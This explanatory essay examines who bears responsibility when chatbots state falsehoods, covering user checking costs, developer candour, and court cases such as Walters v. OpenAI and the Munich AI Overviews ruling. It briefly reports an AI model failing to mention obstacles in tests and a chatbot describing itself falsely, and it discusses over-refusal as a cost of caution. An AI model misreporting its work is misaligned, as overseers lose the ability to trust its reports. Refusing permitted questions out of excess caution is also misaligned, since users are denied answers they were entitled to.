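Suppose the woman who takes warfarin asks a chatbot on a pharmacy's website about ibuprofen, and it wrongly answers that the two are safe together. She takes the tablets and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. She could have read the leaflet in the box. The pharmacy could have made the chatbot look up every pair of drugs in a standard list. The company that trained the model could have measured how often it got such questions wrong, and told the pharmacy.

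Epistemic responsibility is the set of duties a person or organisation has when forming, checking or spreading beliefs, including beliefs that others form by relying on what it says. It is wider than legal liability. Someone who passes on an unchecked rumour about a neighbour may break no law but still fails in this responsibility.

A user owes checking in proportion to the stakes. If an answer has probability $e$ of being wrong, a wrong answer would do harm $L$, and a check that always reveals the truth costs $c$, then checking is worthwhile when

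$$eL > c$$

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers about train times are wrong. If a wrong answer would delay a traveller by an hour, skipping the check adds three minutes of delay on average, so a two-minute check is worthwhile. If another train leaves ten minutes later, skipping the check adds only half a minute on average, so the check isn't worthwhile. Harm to other people counts too, so a lawyer should check an answer more carefully before using it in a brief than before using it to settle an argument at dinner.

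Users can often judge $L$ and $c$, but they rarely know $e$. Developers therefore owe it to users to measure errors and report them candidly, since they have the model, the money for large tests and, for their own products, records of what people ask. Deployers owe it to users to match the product to its audience, given the errors they know about. A model that gets one dose in twenty wrong might suit pharmacists, who would notice a strange dose, but not their customers.

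One party's failure doesn't remove another party's obligations. Wang and Kantarcioglu write that users "remain fully responsible for the final content". That is fair to say of a student who hands in an essay with invented references, but the developer may still have had obligations to the student.

### The argument for a duty on companies

The case for a duty on companies, which would support premise 5, makes four claims:

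- Companies know that their chatbots state falsehoods.
- They present the answers in a form that invites belief.
- Users can't easily tell the false answers from the true ones.
- Companies can reduce the harm more cheaply than anyone else.

The last claim relies on an idea from the economics of accidents. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

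Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, give the strongest version of the argument. They worry less about blatant inventions than about "careless speech", which includes subtle errors, oversimplifications and one-sided answers that only an expert would notice. A chatbot's answer to a factual question is careless speech if an average user would reasonably take it as truthful and it has at least one of seven faults: it contains a false statement, draws on a single viewpoint, omits vital context, gives no sign of uncertainty, cites no sources, cites sources it isn't based on, or summarises a source inaccurately.

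One of their examples has several of these faults. In December 2023 they asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. Johnson had not been indicted, but Bing mixed him up with Donald Trump. It answered with a scandal and linked to a Financial Times article about both men's troubles.

Wachter and colleagues blame the companies' design decisions and don't accuse the model of carelessness, since they doubt that a model can care about anything. They also think "bullshit" only partly describes current chatbots, because developers do train models towards truth, but also towards other aims such as helpfulness and profit.

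Careless speech harms individuals by misinforming them. It harms society more slowly, as common views crowd out minority ones and later models learn from the errors of earlier ones when generated text spreads across the web. Because much of this harm has no single victim, Wachter and colleagues want a duty that applies in advance, not just a right to sue afterwards. The European Union's updated product liability rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so the patient with internal bleeding might have a claim, but a pupil who had learned a false date would not.

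Researchers found duties to tell the truth in European law, but mostly for particular professions, sectors and public bodies. A medical chatbot falls between a health website and a doctor, both of which the law already regulates to some extent. The researchers propose requiring companies to bring their models closer to established fact, draw on a variety of sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public. In practice, according to the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), this would include being open about training data and the models' limitations, and building fact checking and confidence scores into the answers.

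One drawback of their definition is that a single fault is enough, so a correct answer that cites no source can count as careless speech. Their claim that language models inevitably produce careless speech therefore doesn't show that the models inevitably produce many falsehoods. They also concede that nobody can yet fully describe the harm to society, although Yin's estimate of nearly 147,000 invented citations in 2025 measures one part of it.

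### Objections to the duty

A company can know that its chatbot makes mistakes without knowing about any particular mistake. Newspapers are in the same position, and nobody calls an editor careless just because some article next year will contain an error. But this general knowledge still creates duties, which editors meet by checking copy and printing corrections. Once someone reports a particular falsehood, the company knows about that one too.

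Companies can also reply that they warn their users. Wachter and colleagues compared the warnings from 2023 and 2024 with the companies' descriptions of the same products.

| Product | How the company described it | What it warned |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, August 2023 | Able to generate "human-like text" | It may be inaccurate about people, places or facts |
| Bing, August 2023 | "Get an actual answer" | Answers may sound convincing but be incomplete or inaccurate |
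| Gemini, May 2024 | Help with writing, planning and learning | Users should double-check, and the tool for double-checking can be wrong too |

By May 2024, OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's warning with "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Such warnings are honest, but Bing's slogan encouraged the belief that its warning cautioned against. Experiments have had mixed results on whether such warnings change what people believe.

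A third objection is that adults are entitled to choose imperfect tools. People buy second-hand cars and follow racing tips, and most regular chatbot users have caught one in a mistake. This is a good reason not to ban chatbots that are sometimes wrong. But a buyer can have a second-hand car inspected, while a chatbot user can seldom learn the error rate for questions like theirs. The objection therefore supports a duty of candour, because people can accept a risk only if they know roughly how large it is. It also doesn't apply to people a chatbot makes false claims about, since they may never have used it.

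The strongest objection is that such duties could make chatbots too cautious. A chatbot can make fewer false statements by declining more questions, but it will then withhold some correct answers, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it abstained whenever two of its answers disagreed. A duty that demanded the same caution for film recommendations as for drug doses would make chatbots worse for many uses. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a model that won't discuss past violence against an ethnic group could help erase it from the history people learn.

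Users can sometimes prevent harm with less effort than the company can. When Claude invented a finding in Illingworth's paper, he could see the mistake at a glance. But if a chatbot gives 10,000 voters the same wrong deadline, checking it at two minutes each would take them more than 300 hours in total, while the company could correct it once. The company's advantage is clearest for errors that many users receive, and for measuring reliability, which no individual user has the resources to do.

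A legal duty of truth could make companies the judges of what is true. Wachter and colleagues answer that no single body, public or private, should have that role. They want rules about how companies handle evidence and disagreement, with public involvement, instead of an official list of truths. This is reasonable for disputed history, but someone would still have to decide which views to include, and a regulator could abuse that power as easily as a company could. A narrower duty to measure errors, publish the results and correct falsehoods that people report would avoid most of this problem, since it mainly concerns facts such as deadlines, doses and court records. But it would do less about the one-sided answers that Wachter and colleagues fear most.

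### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have so far applied older law to these questions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 after the lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The lawyers had failed to check the cases and then stood by them after the court and the other side questioned them, and Castel found that they had acted in bad faith.

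Some later penalties have been heavier. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who included its false citations in a brief without knowing where they came from. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the case, found the brief persuasive until he looked up the decisions it cited. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after concluding that fines were not deterring others.

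In these rulings, the courts enforced duties that lawyers owe to courts, and none judged the conduct of the companies that made the tools. A lawyer who copied a false citation from a textbook would have broken the same rules. A user can therefore be fully responsible for passing on a falsehood whether or not the developer did anything wrong.

### An airline and its chatbot's promise

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow the discount after the trip. Moffatt travelled and then applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages,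 plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

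Moffatt's conversation took place before or around the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a comparable language model. The decision's reasoning would apply either way, because it concerned what an airline owes a customer who asks about its fares. Air Canada had written the policy and could have tested the chatbot on it at little cost. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like policy.

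### Disclaimers in *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia decided *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case about a developer's liability. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had seen ChatGPT's warnings, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to the law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025).

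The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that, under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could understand it as describing actual facts. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact without trying to verify it. Walters also couldn't recover damages because he had conceded that the answer did him no actual harm.

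The remaining ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this argument would make a developer liable for every mistake, however much care it had taken, and that nobody could then operate a large language model. It accepted the evidence of OpenAI's expert that the company had made great efforts to reduce errors and warn users. Gibson Dunn, OpenAI's law firm in the case, had argued that its client leads the industry in such efforts.

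Eric Goldman thinks Walters's lawsuit against OpenAI is terrible, but he sees problems with the court's reasoning. If a disclaimer is enough to defeat a claim, hardly any claim of this kind can succeed. If courts measure care against industry practice, OpenAI will nearly always pass because it largely sets that practice, while smaller companies may struggle to match it. Walters also hadn't rebutted OpenAI's expert, so the court heard no other account of what a careful developer would do.

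The ruling also depends heavily on the scepticism of the statement's only reader. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that disclaimers may lose force as chatbots become more accurate and people trust them more. A reader who has seen a hundred correct answers under the same warning has some reason to ignore it. Tedone thinks a similar claim might also fail in England, but for a different reason. English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show if the only reader didn't believe the statement.

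### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court reached the opposite result a year later. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It connected the publisher with firms that trick people into subscriptions. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publisher, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The publisher and its parent company complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process the emailed complaint and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text.

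On 28 May the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for what it links to only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that they do so because the web would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges held that an AI Overview isn't necessary in this way, since the links alone make the web manageable.

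They treated the overview as Google's own statement for three reasons. It had its own wording and structure, and it included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The publishers would also have had nobody to sue if Google weren't responsible, because the owners of the linked websites had never made those claims.

Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that many people read only the headline of a story, and that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. The AI overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. They also found that Google could have compared the overview with its sources, which supports the claim that companies can often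 prevent such harm cheaply.

The publishers lost on two points. The court rejected their complaint about an alleged link with a debt collector because the allegation wasn't damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers hadn't proved it false. The court also refused to ban a statement that the overview didn't contain, even though readers might infer it.

The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's response that "people can dig deeper and verify", the argument the court had just rejected. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was preparing an appeal.

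The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Riehl had read repeated warnings and doubted the answer, whereas anyone could have seen the overview, which carried no warning. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, while the publishers wanted an order for Google to stop, which doesn't require fault under German law. A legal system could, without contradiction, excuse a developer for an error it didn't know about and still order the developer not to repeat it.

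### Cases still in progress

Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its system states. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg applied personality rights law to a chatbot's fabrication, and in May 2026 a court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair competition law. The Hamm case can go to Germany's highest civil court. In Frankfurt, judges accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false AI Overview, but PPC Land reports that the claimant lost because the overview was not false.

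In July, the Delaware Superior Court let a defamation claim against Google proceed in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The plaintiff, activist Robby Starbuck, lists 22 false statements by Google's AI products from August to October 2025, including invented rape accusations and a criminal record. He had dropped an earlier case against Meta over its chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

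Google relied on *Walters*, but the Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after the parties had gathered evidence. Adams had no record of which warnings Google had shown to whom, so she left the question of their effect for later. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements appeared. If he can prove that Google knew of the falsehoods and did nothing, his case on fault will be much stronger than Walters's.

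Part of Starbuck's evidence is that the chatbot allegedly told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the chatbot a habitual source of falsehoods while asking the court to believe it on these points. Adams allowed the allegations because, at this stage, a claim only has to be possible. They are weak evidence, since a chatbot can describe itself falsely, as ChatGPT did when explaining its answer about Saturn.

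American online services often escape such claims under Section 230, which protects them from liability for what their users post. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer discuss why it doesn't cover text that a company's own AI generates. They also say that lawsuits like Starbuck's could expose AI companies to a wave of expensive litigation.

Walters, Starbuck and the German publishers all complained of damage to their reputations. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a claim closer to the warfarin example. A pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the blood supply to the lungs. In *Walters*, a disclaimer helped to show that a reader hadn't believed a statement about someone else. A disclaimer could matter differently in the pastor's case because he says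 he believed the answer and acted on it. A court would then have to decide whether his belief was reasonable.

### What companies undertake, and who checks

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, organises it around five values, including honesty and transparency. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. An earlier version already treated a wrong answer as worse than no answer. These are aims, and users can't learn from them how often a model falls short.

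Developers come closer to the candour they owe when they publish test results. OpenAI publishes hallucination rates in its system cards, and Anthropic has reported a score that subtracts errors from correct answers. Some results are unflattering, such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention obstacles in two tests. But each company chooses its own questions and conditions, so a pharmacy that wanted to know how often a model gets drug interactions wrong would usually have to run its own tests.

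Wachter and colleagues complain that current incentives lead developers to reduce their own liability instead of making models more truthful. *Walters* gives this some support, because the court counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favor, and a warning costs less than a better model. But the court also credited OpenAI's work on reducing errors, so a developer that only added a disclaimer couldn't count on the same result.

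Full Fact argues that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework". It cites the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC there was now broad agreement that independent auditors need access to the companies' systems. These auditors would report to regulators, academics and other outsiders. Full Fact wants to hold chatbots to the standards it applies to people in public life, and it plans to publish further assessments over the next year.

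Its five criteria cover more than whether statements are true. Transparency means a chatbot should communicate uncertainty, cite good sources and separate fact from opinion. Timeliness means it should recognise when its knowledge may be out of date, and consistency means it should give the same answer when a question is reworded. Several of these criteria address faults on Wachter and colleagues' list. Full Fact's results, with many accurate answers and some outdated ones, show why outside tests are useful, since a company could truthfully report either kind and leave out the other.

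An outside group can test only the questions it thinks of, and Full Fact graded answers to 22 questions. An auditor with access to real conversations could sample them at random, with names and other private details removed, and give users an estimate of the missing $e$. Companies would have to hand over sensitive data, and the auditor would need to be independent enough to publish a bad result.

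### Whether the duty would lapse if errors became rare

The duty depends on evidence that errors are common enough to matter in a particular use, and that users miss many of them. The tests of voting answers and the experiment with the wrong dose of labetalol provide such evidence. The duty doesn't require proof that hallucination is inevitable or that chatbots are indifferent to truth. Now that catalogues such as Borji's archive and Charlotin's database exist, no developer can plausibly say it didn't know that chatbots invent facts and citations. That knowledge is enough to create a duty to measure how often they do it.

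Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and its users check half of all answers. Then 5% of the answers will mislead them. If the error rate falls to 1%, users may reasonably check less often. If they then check only 5% of answers, 0.95% will mislead them. They are much better off, but they now catch one error in twenty instead of one in two, and the rest will get through unless the company catches them.

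The rule that checking is worthwhile when $eL > c$ applies to companies as well as users, so a lower error rate $e$ would justify less spending on precautions and fewer refusals. Scale strengthens the case for precautions, because a widely used chatbot gives many wrong answers even at a very low error rate, and a company may be able to prevent many of them with a single repair.

Companies would owe some things whatever their average error rate. Only continued measurement could show that errors had become rare and stayed rare after each new model. The Munich publishers would have suffered the same damage if every other AI Overview had been perfect. Wachter and colleagues' concern about one-sided answers would remain even if every sentence were true. A pharmacy whose chatbot got one drug interaction in 100,000 wrong could reasonably remove the warning from most of its answers, but it would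 still have to correct a wrong answer about warfarin as soon as a customer reported it.
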